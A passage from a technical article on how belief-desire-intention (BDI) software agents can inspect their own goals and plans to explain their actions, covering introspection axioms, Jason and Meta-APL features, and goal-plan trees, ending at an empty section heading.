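# Self-explanation and introspection in BDI agents

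## What a BDI agent is, and what counts as explaining an action

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning over explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Researchers have used BDI agents to control spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots, and to play characters in training simulations. Because the program stores its beliefs and goals as separate, named items, a programmer can read them, and in principle so can the program. Introspection is an agent's ability to query its own beliefs, goals, plans and decisions, or to hold beliefs about them. In self-explanation, the agent uses this ability to answer the question "why did you do that?"

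People have practical reasons to ask an agent why it acted as it did. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that people who can question a system about its choices can become confident over time that it reasons competently. After an accident or a near miss, an investigator will want to know what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve. Explanations are also useful in everyday tasks. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a user who asks a robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher first and opens it because it cannot open the door with its hands full. To a user who does not know this, the robot seems to be ignoring the cups.

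### From a theory of planning to a program

The BDI vocabulary comes from philosophy. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for a program, which was meant to deal with the time that reasoning takes. In decision theory, an agent weighs every available course of action and takes the one with the highest expected utility. The planning programs of the day worked out a sequence of steps from a starting state that they assumed would not change. The world may change before either kind of reasoning finishes.

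An earlier commitment reduces how much an agent has to deliberate. A person who has decided to attend a meeting doesn't need to keep weighing whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of her day around it. Her plan can be partial. She may decide to pick up a book on the way and leave open which route to take and which credit card to use. The plan should also fit her other plans. Spending all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan merely to buy it. And it should be fairly stable, because a plan that she constantly reconsiders saves her no effort. Bratman and colleagues did not want the commitment to be irrevocable, so their design includes an override, a list of conditions under which the agent reconsiders a plan. The designer has to work out how sensitive the override should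 be.

Agiollo and Omicini (2025) define the three terms for software in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world, itself and other agents, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states of affairs the agent is to bring about, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit, and they must be consistent. In a running program, pursuing an intention usually means that the agent has selected a plan to execute. The psychological terms therefore name data structures: a store of facts (the belief base), a set of goals, and a set of partly executed plans. Many applications drop the distinction between a desire and a goal. Wang and colleagues do so because their robot has a fixed set of tasks and adopts every desire as a goal at once.

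The word "plan" can mislead newcomers because it has two meanings. Bratman and colleagues reserved it for plans an agent has adopted, and kept the recipes it merely knows about in a "plan library". Programmers call the recipe itself a plan, and use "intention" for a plan the agent has committed to.

### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Working out a plan from first principles often takes too long for a program that must react in real time. The Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky introduced in 1987, instead uses plans that programmers write in advance. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the common ancestor of many later systems. One descendant is AgentSpeak, a small logic-based language that Rao published in 1996. The main languages today are 2APL, GOAL and AgentSpeak, which programmers usually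 run in an extended form on a platform called Jason. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) lists JACK and Jadex alongside them.

A plan in these languages typically has a trigger, a context condition and a body. In AgentSpeak notation one looks like this:

```
+!have_coffee : have_money
    <- goto(shop); pay(shop); get_coffee(shop).
```

The trigger stands before the colon. The plus sign marks something new and the exclamation mark a goal to achieve, so this plan responds to a new goal of having coffee. The context condition, after the colon, is what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable. The arrow introduces the body, here a sequence of three actions. The rule adapts a scenario from *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues. Jo, a visiting academic, can get poor free coffee from a staff kitchen with a staff card, get good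 free coffee from a machine in Ann's office when Ann is in, or buy very good coffee from a shop.

Wang and colleagues define the same structure formally. A plan π is a triple (τ, γ, β) of trigger, context condition and body. When an event matches τ and the agent's beliefs B entail γ (written B ⊨ γ), the agent adopts π as its intention. The definition does not specify what happens when two plans pass both tests, and much of the interest in explanation concerns this case.

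Suppose a software agent in Jo's position has three coffee plans, one for each source. The cycle starts with an event. An event can be external, as when the agent perceives a change or receives a message, or internal, as when a plan posts a subgoal or fails. Here the event is the new goal of having coffee. The interpreter, the part of the platform that runs the cycle, collects the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event. All three coffee plans match, but a plan for printing a document would not.

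Next, the interpreter checks each plan's context condition against the belief base. The agent believes that a staff card is available, that it has money and that Ann is out, so the office plan is ruled out and the kitchen and shop plans remain. Unless the programmer supplies a different rule, Jason selects the first usable plan in program order. Suppose this is the shop plan. It becomes an intention, and the interpreter executes its first step, `goto(shop)`, before checking for new events and repeating the cycle. A step can also be a subgoal. In the kitchen plan, for example, the agent first has to get a staff card, and the interpreter would look for a plan for that subgoal in the same way. Goals, subgoals and actions linked like this form a goal-plan tree.

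The interpreter tested the context conditions against the beliefs the agent held when it chose a plan. If Ann returns to her office while the agent is walking to the shop, her earlier absence is still part of the explanation, although the belief base no longer contains it. The selection step is harder to explain. If the agent took the shop plan because a programmer typed it above the kitchen plan, no belief or goal records this. In Bratman's account the agent itself weighs the competing options, but here the programmer may have weighed them in advance and left only the result, as the order of the plans in a file.

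### How people explain what someone did

Winikoff and colleagues argue that, instead of just printing its variables, a program should answer "why?" with the concepts people already use to explain one another's behaviour, because familiar concepts are easier to follow. They cite experiments in which people explained robots' behaviour with the same concepts. They also draw on the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how ordinary people explain behaviour. Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, gives researchers rules for sorting such explanations into four modes: causes, reasons, causal histories of reasons, and enabling factors.

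The coder first asks whether the speaker sees the behaviour as intentional. If not, the explanation is a cause, as in "Anne yawned in the lecture because she had slept too little." It makes no sense to ask what her purpose was, and she need not have known the cause or even noticed the yawn.

People usually explain intentional behaviour by giving reasons, the considerations on which the person formed the intention to act. According to Malle, the person must have been at least dimly aware of the reason when acting and must have regarded it as reasonable grounds for the action. A coder can test whether something is a reason by adding the words "and that was her reason for choosing to". For example, "Anne knew she was right, and that was her reason for choosing to ignore Greg's arguments" is clumsy but acceptable. The test fails when someone gets a stomach ache from eating too many cherries,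 because nobody chooses a stomach ache, so the cherries are a cause. Reasons can be desires, which can be fulfilled, beliefs, which can be true or false, or valuings, such as liking or enjoying something, which are neither desires nor beliefs. Work on BDI agents has used a narrower notion of valuing. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) treats a valuing as a statement that the agent preferred one option to another.

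A causal history explains where the reasons came from. Jarron gave in because he is good-natured, but he did not think "I am good-natured, therefore I should give in". Knobe and Malle make the same point with a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason can be that he broke a window, but it cannot be that she is a tyrant, however much her temperament contributed.

Enabling factors explain how a person managed to do what she intended, not why she intended it. An example is "Phoebe got all her work done because she had a lot of coffee."

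The same words can fall under different modes. When "because she was hungry" explains why Anne stole some peaches, Malle codes it as a reason, a desire to relieve her hunger. When it explains why she invited Ben to lunch, he codes it as a causal history, since hunger does not explain why she asked Ben. The difference depends on what Anne had in mind when she decided, which someone coding a human explanation has to guess. With a BDI agent, one can check whether the interpreter consulted an item when it adopted the plan. It consulted `have_money`, so the belief that the agent had money is a fair candidate for a reason, while the programmer's habit of listing the shop first, which it did not consult, looks more like causal history. Winikoff and colleagues take reasons to be the most relevant mode for software that explains its decisions, and the fit with BDI programs is close. Desires correspond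 to goals and beliefs to beliefs, though they had to add valuings to the model.

The list of reasons leaves out intentions, even though they are part of the BDI model. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, explain that an intention precedes every intentional act, so "she did it because she intended to" only repeats what anyone asking why she did it already assumes. In a BDI agent, every action in the body of a plan comes from some intention, so that answer would fit all of them equally well. "I wanted coffee and I had money" is a better explanation because without that goal or that belief, the interpreter would not have picked the shop plan.

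Some true reasons are not worth stating, either. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a review of social science research, reports that people favour desires over beliefs when they explain an action, and leave out a belief when it is clear to the listener.

### Five questions inside one

Harbers and colleagues built agents for virtual training, where software plays a trainee's team member, colleague or opponent and the trainee may want to know afterwards why the software acted as it did. They found that "why did you perform this action?" can stand for five narrower questions, which they illustrate with a phone call to a friend on his birthday. The right-hand column below adds where in a BDI agent one would look for each answer.

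| Sub-question | Answer about the call | Where a BDI agent might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What goal did you try to achieve? | I wanted to wish him a happy birthday. | The goal that the plan serves |
| Why do you want to achieve this goal? | I know that he appreciates birthday calls. | A higher goal, or a belief behind the goal |
| Why does this action achieve that goal? | Calling someone allows one to talk to that person. | Domain knowledge, often absent from the program |
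| Why did you perform the action at this time? | Today is his birthday. | The trigger, or a condition that has become true |
| Why this action and not another? | I had no time to visit him; or, a call is more personal than an email. | The conditions of the other plans, or a preference |

The split distinguishes things that Malle's modes combine or omit, such as what explains an action's timing. A birthday that prompts a call is hardly an enabling factor in Malle's sense, but it is an obvious thing to mention when events trigger plans. Another is why the action achieves the goal, which a BDI program tends to be poorly equipped to explain. The coffee rule records that going to the shop is a way of having coffee, but not why shops have coffee, because the interpreter does not need that information. Harbers and colleagues accept that a developer will sometimes have to add information solely for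 the explanation, much as builders of expert systems added justifications to reasoning steps.

Their match between the two schemes is looser where they class the friend's fondness for phone calls as a causal history because it lies behind the goal. Under Malle's coding rule, it would seem to be a reason, provided that the caller had it in mind when she decided to call. For an agent builder, the label matters less than whether the program represents the fondness at all.

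An explanation of an action can be correct but unhelpful. Harbers and colleagues built an agent that plays a future employee negotiating terms of employment. In their first version, the agent's goals followed the phases of a negotiation. Asked why it had proposed a 40-hour week, it would have answered that it wanted to explore both sides' wishes on working hours. They then rewrote the goals around the character's own interests, without changing its actions. In this version, the agent proposed 40 hours because it wanted enough time to prepare for a trip around the world. Harbers and colleagues judged the second set of explanations much more useful, but they relied on face validity and did not test the explanations on users. The explanations depend heavily on the person who writes the goals, since an observer of the agent's actions could not have told the two versions apart.

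An agent needs four things to answer such questions from its own workings. Its beliefs, goals and plans have to be explicit items in the program, so that an answer can refer to them. It needs access to how the interpreter uses those items; otherwise it can name the two usable coffee plans but not explain why it chose one of them. It needs introspection, because it can't cite a goal it can't inspect, even if that goal steers the interpreter. It also needs memory, because people ask about an action after it has happened, when the agent may have achieved the goal and dropped it, and Ann may be back at her desk.

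BDI languages largely meet the need for explicit concepts. What follows covers the harder requirements in order, starting with what an agent can believe about its own goals, then the task structure that connects those goals to actions, and then the log that preserves what happened. The agent needs all three before it can work out its reasons.

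## Introspection: an agent's beliefs about its own goals

A BDI agent can have a goal without believing that it has one. The interpreter works on goals separately from the beliefs in the belief base, and the reasoning cycle does not automatically copy goals into that base. Agiollo and Omicini include the agent itself among the things it can have beliefs about, but a programmer still has to arrange for the agent to acquire those beliefs.

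The coffee agent is walking to the shop because it has the goal of having coffee. Its belief base contains the facts that it has money and that Ann is out, but nothing about this goal. If a colleague asks whether it wants coffee, and the agent can only search its belief base, it finds no answer and cannot report the goal it is acting on.

A programmer might try to fix this by having the plan record the goal as a belief and delete the belief at the end:

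```
+!have_coffee : have_money
    <- +pursuing(have_coffee);
       goto(shop); pay(shop); get_coffee(shop);
       -pursuing(have_coffee).
```

In a plan's body, a plus sign adds a belief and a minus sign removes one. If the card reader at the shop is broken, `pay(shop)` fails and the interpreter abandons the plan before reaching the last line. Unless the programmer has written another plan to handle the failure, the goal disappears too, but the belief stays. An hour later the agent will still report that it is pursuing coffee, although it is doing nothing to get any.

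Both faults can go unnoticed for a long time because the agent's behaviour depends on its goals, not on its beliefs about them. The agent may behave well until somebody asks it about its goals and it answers incorrectly.

### The introspection axioms

The standard logical treatment rules out the agent that cannot report its goal. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe an agent's beliefs using possible worlds. The agent believes φ, written BEL(φ), exactly when φ is true in every world it currently regards as possible. If the coffee agent does not know whether Ann is in her office, she is there in some of these worlds and out in others, so the agent believes neither that she is in nor that she is out. Each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open to the agent.

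Goals and intentions work in the same way, with a set of worlds for each. GOAL(φ) holds when φ is true in every world the agent wants to be in, and INTEND(φ) when φ is true in every world it has committed itself to trying to bring about. A statement such as GOAL(φ) is itself true or false in a world, so it can stand inside BEL. Rao and Georgeff use this to state two axioms, in which ⊃ means "implies":

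```
AI4    INTEND(φ) ⊃ BEL(INTEND(φ))
AI5    GOAL(φ)   ⊃ BEL(GOAL(φ))
```

Under AI5, an agent that has a goal believes that it has that goal, and under AI4 the same holds for intentions. In terms of worlds, an agent that wants coffee must want coffee in every world it regards as possible, so it cannot be unsure whether it wants coffee, even if it is unsure whether Ann is in. Under AI6, INTEND(φ) ⊃ GOAL(INTEND(φ)), an agent that intends something also has the goal of intending it. AI7, done(e) ⊃ BEL(done(e)), makes the agent aware of each basic action it has just carried out, but not of whether the action succeeded. Since done(e) refers only to the immediate past, AI7 does not provide the agent with a history.

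For beliefs about beliefs, Rao and Georgeff adopt a system that logicians call KD45. The letters and digits name its axioms. K makes an agent believe whatever follows from its beliefs, and D keeps the beliefs consistent. The other two are about introspection:

```
4      BEL(φ)  ⊃ BEL(BEL(φ))       positive introspection
5      ¬BEL(φ) ⊃ BEL(¬BEL(φ))      negative introspection
```

If an agent with positive introspection believes the shop is open, it also believes that it has this belief. If an agent with negative introspection does not believe the shop is open, it believes that it lacks this belief. Negative introspection is demanding for people, since it would be odd to say that someone who has never heard of the shop believes she lacks a belief about its opening hours. It is more plausible for a program with a finite belief base, because the program can search the base and find nothing.

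AI5 is a positive axiom only. It runs from goals to beliefs about goals, and it leaves open what an agent believes about goals it does not have. The agent that failed to pay for its coffee therefore satisfies it. That agent has a false belief about its goals, but there is no goal it has failed to notice. To exclude it one needs the converse:

```
BEL(GOAL(φ)) ⊃ GOAL(φ)
```

Rao and Georgeff note that the implications in AI4 to AI6 can be replaced with equivalences, which reduces nested statements to simple ones. "The agent believes it has the goal" and "the agent has the goal" then become interchangeable. Their basic system does not include these equivalences.

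The converse makes the agent infallible about which goals it has. It also brings in negative introspection about goals, which takes a few steps to see. Suppose the agent does not have the goal φ. By the converse, it does not believe that it has it. By axiom 5, it believes that it does not believe this. The agent also believes AI5 itself, since an agent in this logic believes every axiom, and so it believes that if it had the goal it would believe so. It can then conclude that it does not have the goal:

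```
¬GOAL(φ) ⊃ BEL(¬GOAL(φ))
```

The converse also holds. If an agent always believes that it lacks the goals it lacks, then believing it has one of them would make its beliefs contradictory, which D forbids. So within this system, being infallible about one's goals is equivalent to being aware of every goal one lacks. In practice, this property lets the agent correctly reply, "No, I wasn't trying to do that."

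This is a much weaker demand than having true beliefs in general. Rao and Georgeff state the general demand as a separate axiom, BEL(φ) ⊃ φ. They remark that real agents will often fail to meet it, because it covers beliefs about whether their intentions will succeed. For example, an agent could be wrong about Ann, the shop and the card reader and still be infallible about wanting coffee.

### Why the axioms are not a specification

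A programmer who tried to implement AI5 by adding a belief for every goal would never finish. An agent with the goal of having coffee must believe that it has this goal. By positive introspection, it must then believe that it has that belief, and so on without end. The goals themselves are also too numerous, because goals in this logic are closed under implication. An agent that wants coffee also has the goal of having coffee or tea, and it has every logical truth as a goal. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this problem, known as logical omniscience, which affects most logics of this type. They note that a different semantics would partly relieve it, but they keep the traditional one.

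No program has goals in that sense. A goal in a BDI program is a particular term that somebody wrote down, such as `have_coffee`, and `have_coffee_or_tea` is not a goal of the agent unless somebody wrote that down too. For the goals a program does contain, AI5 specifies what must hold at a given moment but not the mechanism. An agent can meet the condition by storing nothing about its goals and looking them up when it needs to, or by keeping a perfectly maintained copy of each one. These approaches differ in the resources they need and in how they fail.

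The axioms also don't require an agent to have beliefs about which goal an intention serves, and an explanation needs those beliefs. An agent can satisfy AI4 and AI5, believing that it wants coffee and that it intends to go to the shop, without believing that it is going to the shop in order to get coffee. That link belongs to the task structure, which the agent has to represent separately.

### Looking a goal up

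The simplest way for an agent to access its own goals is to query the live data. Jason has built-in operations, called internal actions, that a programmer can use in a plan to do this. According to the reference page Jason's *Class desire*, `.desire(D)` is true if an event with D as a new goal is waiting, or if D is a goal in one of the agent's intentions. `.intend(G)`, described in Jason's *Class intend*, is narrower and is true only if an intention contains a plan that G triggered. When an agent is given the goal of having coffee, `.desire(have_coffee)` is true at once, and `.intend(have_coffee)` becomes true when the interpreter adopts a plan for it. `.intend` also searches intentions that are waiting for something, so `.intend(have_coffee)` stays true while the agent stands in a queue.

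With these operations the coffee agent can answer its colleague without storing anything:

```
+!answer(coffee) : .desire(have_coffee)
    <- .print("Yes, I am trying to get coffee.").
+!answer(coffee)
    <- .print("No, I am not.").
```

The agent reaches the second plan only if the query in the first has failed. This amounts to a crude form of negative introspection, in which the agent treats any goal it cannot find as one it does not have. The answer cannot be out of date, because if paying fails and the goal disappears, the next query fails too.

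An optional second argument returns the identifier of the intention that contains the goal, and `.intention` gives details of that intention's state. Jason also has a query for suspended goals. With a variable in place of the goal, `.intend(G)` returns every intended goal in turn. Called from inside the plan above, its results would include `answer(coffee)`, because answering the question is now one of the agent's goals. An agent that lists its goals for a user would have to leave out entries like that one.

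Other languages put the query where the agent chooses its actions. In GOAL, a programmer can write a rule such as `if goal(have(coffee)), bel(have(money)) then goto(shop)`, which tests both the goal base and the belief base. In 2APL, a rule for choosing a plan starts with a goal, which the interpreter matches against the goal base, and the plan itself can also test the goal base. This is convenient for explanation because the agent can report a goal using the same condition that lets it act on that goal.

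However, a live query covers only the agent's current goals. Once the agent has its coffee, `.desire(have_coffee)` fails, which is when somebody might ask why it went out. `.desire` and `.intend` also do not return plans that the agent could have used but did not.

### Keeping a copy

The stored belief `pursuing(have_coffee)`, by contrast, is an ordinary belief, so the agent can use it in rules or send it to another agent, and the programmer can keep it for as long as it is useful. If the last line of the plan added `pursued(have_coffee)` as well as deleting the old belief, the agent would remember having had the goal.

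The program has to update the copy however the goal ends, and a plan running to its last line is only one of the ways. In Jason, a different plan can remove the goal with `.drop_desire`, or end it early with `.succeed_goal` or `.fail_goal`. *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) describes an interpreter for the Procedural Reasoning System that tries each usable plan for a goal exactly once and drops the goal when all of them have failed. It also drops a goal when the agent comes to believe that somebody else has achieved it. If Ann turned up with a cup of coffee, this interpreter would drop the goal, and no line in the shop plan would run to correct the copy. The extra steps for updating the copy can also disturb the plan that contains them, a problem that belongs in the discussion of the execution log.

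Jadex offers a middle way between storing beliefs about goals and querying the goal base. A programmer can define a belief as an expression that the platform evaluates whenever the agent consults it. If the expression reads the goal base, the agent has something that looks like a belief about its goals and always matches the current ones. Like a query, it keeps no record of goals that are gone.

### Reasoning about one's own plans

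Queries and copies let an agent find out what its goals are. Metalevel reasoning goes further by letting the agent have plans about its own goals, plans and intentions. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) had this from early on. Georgeff and Ingrand used it to handle malfunctions in the space shuttle's Reaction Control System, the set of thrusters and tanks that controls which way the shuttle points. The PRS database held facts about valves and pressures, and could also hold what they call metalevel expressions, which describe the system's own beliefs, goals and intentions. Besides plans for dealing with faults, PRS had metalevel plans for choosing among usable plans, reordering or suspending intentions, and working out how much time was left for reasoning.

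In their example, the system has three intentions at once. One is waiting for the pressure in a fuel tank to fall below a threshold. Another has just posted the goal of connecting two subsystems and is waiting for a way to achieve it. The third is a metalevel plan for choosing how to make the connection.

Like any other plan, a metalevel plan has a trigger, but the trigger is usually an event inside the system, such as several plans becoming usable at once, a failure to achieve a goal, or the reactivation of a suspended intention. If no metalevel plan responds, the interpreter uses a fixed rule that runs in bounded time. If one does respond, its decision overrides the rule. The interpreter can interrupt a metalevel plan after each primitive step, so the system still detects a new alarm while deliberating. Metalevel plans make decisions slower, and Georgeff and Ingrand observe that a system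 that runs them often will be cautious, while one that rarely runs them will be bold. Their shuttle system needed very little metalevel planning. It chose between plans according to how each had come up and what priority it had, which they describe as quite a weak form of planning.

The coffee agent took the shop plan because a programmer had typed it above the kitchen plan. With a metalevel plan, it could respond to the fact that two plans were usable and pick the one with the better coffee. The program would then represent the number of usable plans and the preference for good coffee explicitly instead of relying on line order, and an explanation of the choice could refer to them.

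Meta-APL, a later research language, makes more of this machinery visible. Leask and Logan, in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL*, give each plan that the agent might carry out an identifier, and the program can then ask questions about it. This rule makes an idle agent adopt a plan:

```
not intention(_), plan(i, _)  ->  add-intention(i)
```

If the agent currently has no intention and `i` is a plan it could carry out, it commits to `i`. In most BDI languages, the interpreter does this internally.

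The language also has a query, `justification(i, j)`, which holds when item `j` in the agent's mental state is a justification for plan `i`. Leask and Logan informally explain a justification as a reason for executing the plan, for example a belief or a goal. One of their examples is a domestic robot with a rule for fetching beer, which applies when the owner is to have a beer, provided that there is beer in the fridge and the owner is not drunk. After the rule has fired, the robot can use the query to retrieve its plan's justification, `has(owner, beer)`, from its own mental state. This item is a fair answer to the question "why are you going to the fridge?"

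This answer is incomplete, though, because Meta-APL stores as justifications only the items that a programmer lists as reasons in the rule. The conditions about the fridge and the owner's sobriety belong to the context, so Meta-APL does not record them as justifications. In Malle's scheme, however, a belief that there was beer in the fridge could be one of the robot's reasons. The housekeeping rules also delete a plan and its justification once the plan is complete.

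Meta-APL lets an agent look up plans it could have used but did not adopt, which Jason's queries do not. The agent creates an instance of every plan it could use before committing to any. The coffee agent would have instances of both the kitchen plan and the shop plan, and it could look up the one it had not adopted until a rule in the next cycle deleted it.

Leask and Logan report that the designers of 3APL, the predecessor of 2APL, considered letting programs control their own reasoning cycle but decided against it, because they thought it would give programmers too much expressive power and make the meta-level hard to program. The designers instead provided a small separate language for controlling the cycle. Leask and Logan find it more natural to use one language for both. They also object to platforms such as Jason, in which a programmer changes how the agent selects plans by rewriting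 functions in the underlying language, because someone reading the agent program then cannot tell how it will run. The agent also cannot query a choice that Java code has made on its behalf, unless that code records the choice somewhere the agent can access.

### Introspection for acting and introspection for explaining

The Procedural Reasoning System and meta-APL let an agent examine its own state so that it can act better. Leask and Logan give the example of a strategy for avoiding conflicts. Before each execution cycle, the agent looks at the next step of every intention. If one intention would move it left and another would move it right, it holds one of them back. Introspection here informs deliberation and so changes what the agent does. When introspection serves only explanation, the agent reports the result to whoever asked and otherwise acts as it would have anyway.

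Deciding and explaining put different demands on a platform that supports introspection. An agent that uses introspection to decide needs the result within the current cycle, and a mistake will change what it does. An explanation can usually wait, and a mistake in it misleads the listener without changing what the agent does. However, an explanation nearly always concerns the past, whereas a choice between two plans depends mostly on the present.

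In 2010, Harbers and colleagues were building a virtual firefighter for training. The programming languages of the day did not give an agent full access to its own workings, but the researchers did not see this as a major drawback, because their firefighter needed information about its goals only when someone explicitly requested an explanation, not to fight fires. A programmer could therefore supply just the information that explanations used, either by having the agent record its reasoning steps as beliefs or by building a separate module. They also saw a risk in the module, because someone might later change how the agent makes a decision and forget to change the part that explains it.

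The argument is convincing when a trainee asks questions after an exercise. The distinction is harder to maintain when explaining is part of what the agent does. In meta-APL, a plan is removed when the item that justified it is removed, so the record that could explain the plan also controls whether it persists. The distinction is also less clear when agents explain themselves to one another, since what one agent reports may change what another does next. Explanation between agents has been studied less. *Engineering Inter-agent Explainability in BDI Agents* (Beaumont, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that research on explaining BDI agents has mostly focused on human listeners.

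### What the languages of 2010 lacked

Harbers and colleagues' complaint was that the information an explanation needs was either implicit in the program or locked inside the interpreter. They named one possible exception, a modelling framework called DESIRE, and even that did not explicitly open up the decision mechanism, which was the part they most wanted. Their firefighter shows why. It normally saves a victim before it puts out a fire, but if there is a danger of explosion it deals with the fire first, because an explosion could create many more victims. In AgentSpeak notation the rules would look like this:

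```
+!respond : explosion_risk  <- !fight_fire.
+!respond : person_inside   <- !rescue.
+!respond : burning         <- !fight_fire.
```

When there is a victim in the house and a danger of explosion, the agent fights the fire, as it should. If the programmer reverses the order of the rules, the agent goes to rescue the victim instead. As with the coffee plans, the priority is encoded only in the order of the lines. The agent can cite its goal and its belief about the explosion danger, but it cannot cite the fact that this danger outweighs rescuing the victim.

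Languages that express control through if-then-else statements have the opposite gap. In such a language, a programmer would write the priority as an explicit test for explosion danger, but the agent's goals and beliefs would not be represented separately, so an explanation could not refer to them. Harbers and colleagues concluded that an explanation needs both kinds of information, and that someone has to make explicit whichever kind the language leaves implicit. They considered their own solution in 2APL ad hoc and wanted platform designers to build in support for this.

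Agents can now access their own goals and intentions, at least in Jason. An agent can check whether it has a goal, whether it has adopted a plan for it, which intention contains it and whether the goal is suspended. The Procedural Reasoning System could describe its own goals and intentions twenty years before the complaint that agents lacked this access.

Access to the decision mechanism has improved less evenly. Meta-APL exposes the candidates and lets the programmer write the selection rule in the agent's own language, but it is a research language. For Jason, the recent work extracts the information from the interpreter and processes it elsewhere. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) attach a logger to each Jason agent. The logger collects events from the reasoning cycle, including when the agent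 selects a plan and when a goal is created, suspended or removed. A separate component turns these events into sentences that a developer or designer can read in a web browser.

*AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, comes closer to what Harbers and colleagues had asked for. It adds two types of message to the agents' communication language. One agent sends AskWhy to request an explanation of an action, and the other replies with TellWhy. The content of the reply is defined in terms of what the agent did, so explaining becomes part of the formal account of how agents communicate. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues have also written a working explainer for Jason agents in the logic programming language Prolog. To compute an answer, it needs a time-stamped trace of the agent's beliefs, its plans and the steps it carried out. The approach ignores built-in operations whose conditions and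 effects nobody has modelled.

None of this recovers a priority that the programmer never wrote down. A logger can record that the interpreter chose the shop plan, but not that the programmer put the shop first because the coffee is better there. GOAL's *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page by the developers of that language, traces the point to research on expert systems in the early 1990s. Much of the knowledge needed to explain those systems was in their designers' heads, not in the systems. The page suggests that an agent may be able to explain why it chose an action but lack what it needs to answer a "why not" question, since the answer can depend on alternatives the designers considered and rejected.

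### Tools that let a person look inside

A platform can show a developer an agent's entire mental state without giving the agent any access to it. Jadex's *Introspector*, despite its name, is a tool of this kind. The developer selects a running agent and sees its beliefs, goals and plans on separate tabs, which update as the agent runs. The developer can also change the value of a belief, terminate a plan or change the state of a goal. In step mode, the developer can follow plan selection as the agent finds the candidates, selects among them and schedules the result. This is the decision mechanism that Harbers and colleagues missed, but the tool shows it only to the developer. A developer who used the tool on the coffee agent could see its goal of having coffee, but the agent, limited to its belief base, still could not answer its colleague.

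A developer can set the tool to keep finished plans and dropped goals on display, marked as removed, until she clears them, but this doesn't benefit the agent itself either.

GOAL's developers apply the same distinction to explanation. They discuss a 2006 design by Taylor and colleagues in which a separate explanation agent answers questions about the agent that acts. The explainer doesn't have to assume much about how the other agent works. But GOAL's developers point out that the result is not a self-explaining agent, and that the explainer may need its own copy of knowledge the acting agent already has. By that standard, Yan and colleagues have built a tool for explaining Jason agents, not agents that explain themselves. This doesn't matter to a developer looking for a bug, but it matters to someone alone in a kitchen with a robot that is driving away from the cups, because she doesn't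 have the developer's tools and can only ask the robot.

Displays for people also simplify what they show. By default, the Introspector arranges goals in a tree, with each subgoal under the goal it serves. Internally, Jadex makes a working copy of the goal each time a plan runs and attaches any subgoals to that copy instead of the original. A developer can switch to a view that shows the copies, but the simplified tree is more useful for working out why the agent is doing something. To explain its own actions, an agent needs a version of this tree that it can query.

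## Representing the task structure as beliefs

The link between walking to the shop and wanting coffee is one branch of the coffee agent's goal-plan tree. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, describes such a tree and calls it a goal hierarchy. A main goal branches into subgoals, which branch again until they reach actions the agent can carry out directly. A subgoal or action can have an adoption condition, which is what the agent must believe before it takes that branch. In a BDI program, this corresponds to the context condition of a plan.

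The tree also has to show how many of the branches below a goal the agent must complete. Getting coffee from the kitchen requires every step, but having coffee requires only one of the three sources. Harbers and colleagues use four relations for this: `all`, `seq`, `one` and `if`. Winikoff keeps `all`, `seq` and `one` and adds two special kinds of choice, `sone` and `xone`.

| Relation | What the agent does with the children of the goal | Source |
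|---|---|---|
| `all` | Achieves every child, in any order | Both |
| `seq` | Achieves every child, in a fixed order | Both |
| `one` | Picks one child and achieves it | Both |
| `if` | Achieves a child only when a certain condition holds | Harbers and colleagues |
| `sone` | Goes through the children in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds | Winikoff |
| `xone` | Picks one child, where the conditions never allow more than one | Winikoff |

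In Winikoff's notation, a tree is either a single action or a goal with children:

```
Tree   ::=  (ActionName, Pre, Post)  |  (GoalName, Type, Child+)
Child  ::=  (Cond, Tree)
Type   ::=  all | seq | one | sone | xone
```

The vertical bar means "or", and the plus sign means that a goal has at least one child. Pre is an action's precondition, which must hold before the agent can carry out the action, and Post is its postcondition, which holds afterwards. For example, being at the shop is a postcondition of going there and a precondition for getting coffee there. Each child has its own adoption condition, Cond.

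In the traditional form of these trees, choices alternate with sets of steps, and only the options in a choice have conditions. The coffee agent's main goal is a choice between kitchen, office and shop. The kitchen option is a sequence: get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get the coffee. Getting a staff card is another choice, between the agent's own card and a colleague's. This form has no `if`, but a builder can express an optional step as a choice between taking it and doing nothing.

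The type of a choice affects what one can conclude from the option the agent took. Suppose the kitchen and the shop are both usable and the agent goes to the shop. Under `one`, the agent preferred the shop. Under `sone`, which matches Jason's default, the agent may have chosen the shop only because it came first. Under `xone`, this situation cannot arise, because the conditions never leave two options open. An interpreter could run an `xone` node the same way it runs a `one` node, so the `xone` label matters only for explaining the choice.

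### Trees from task analysis and planning

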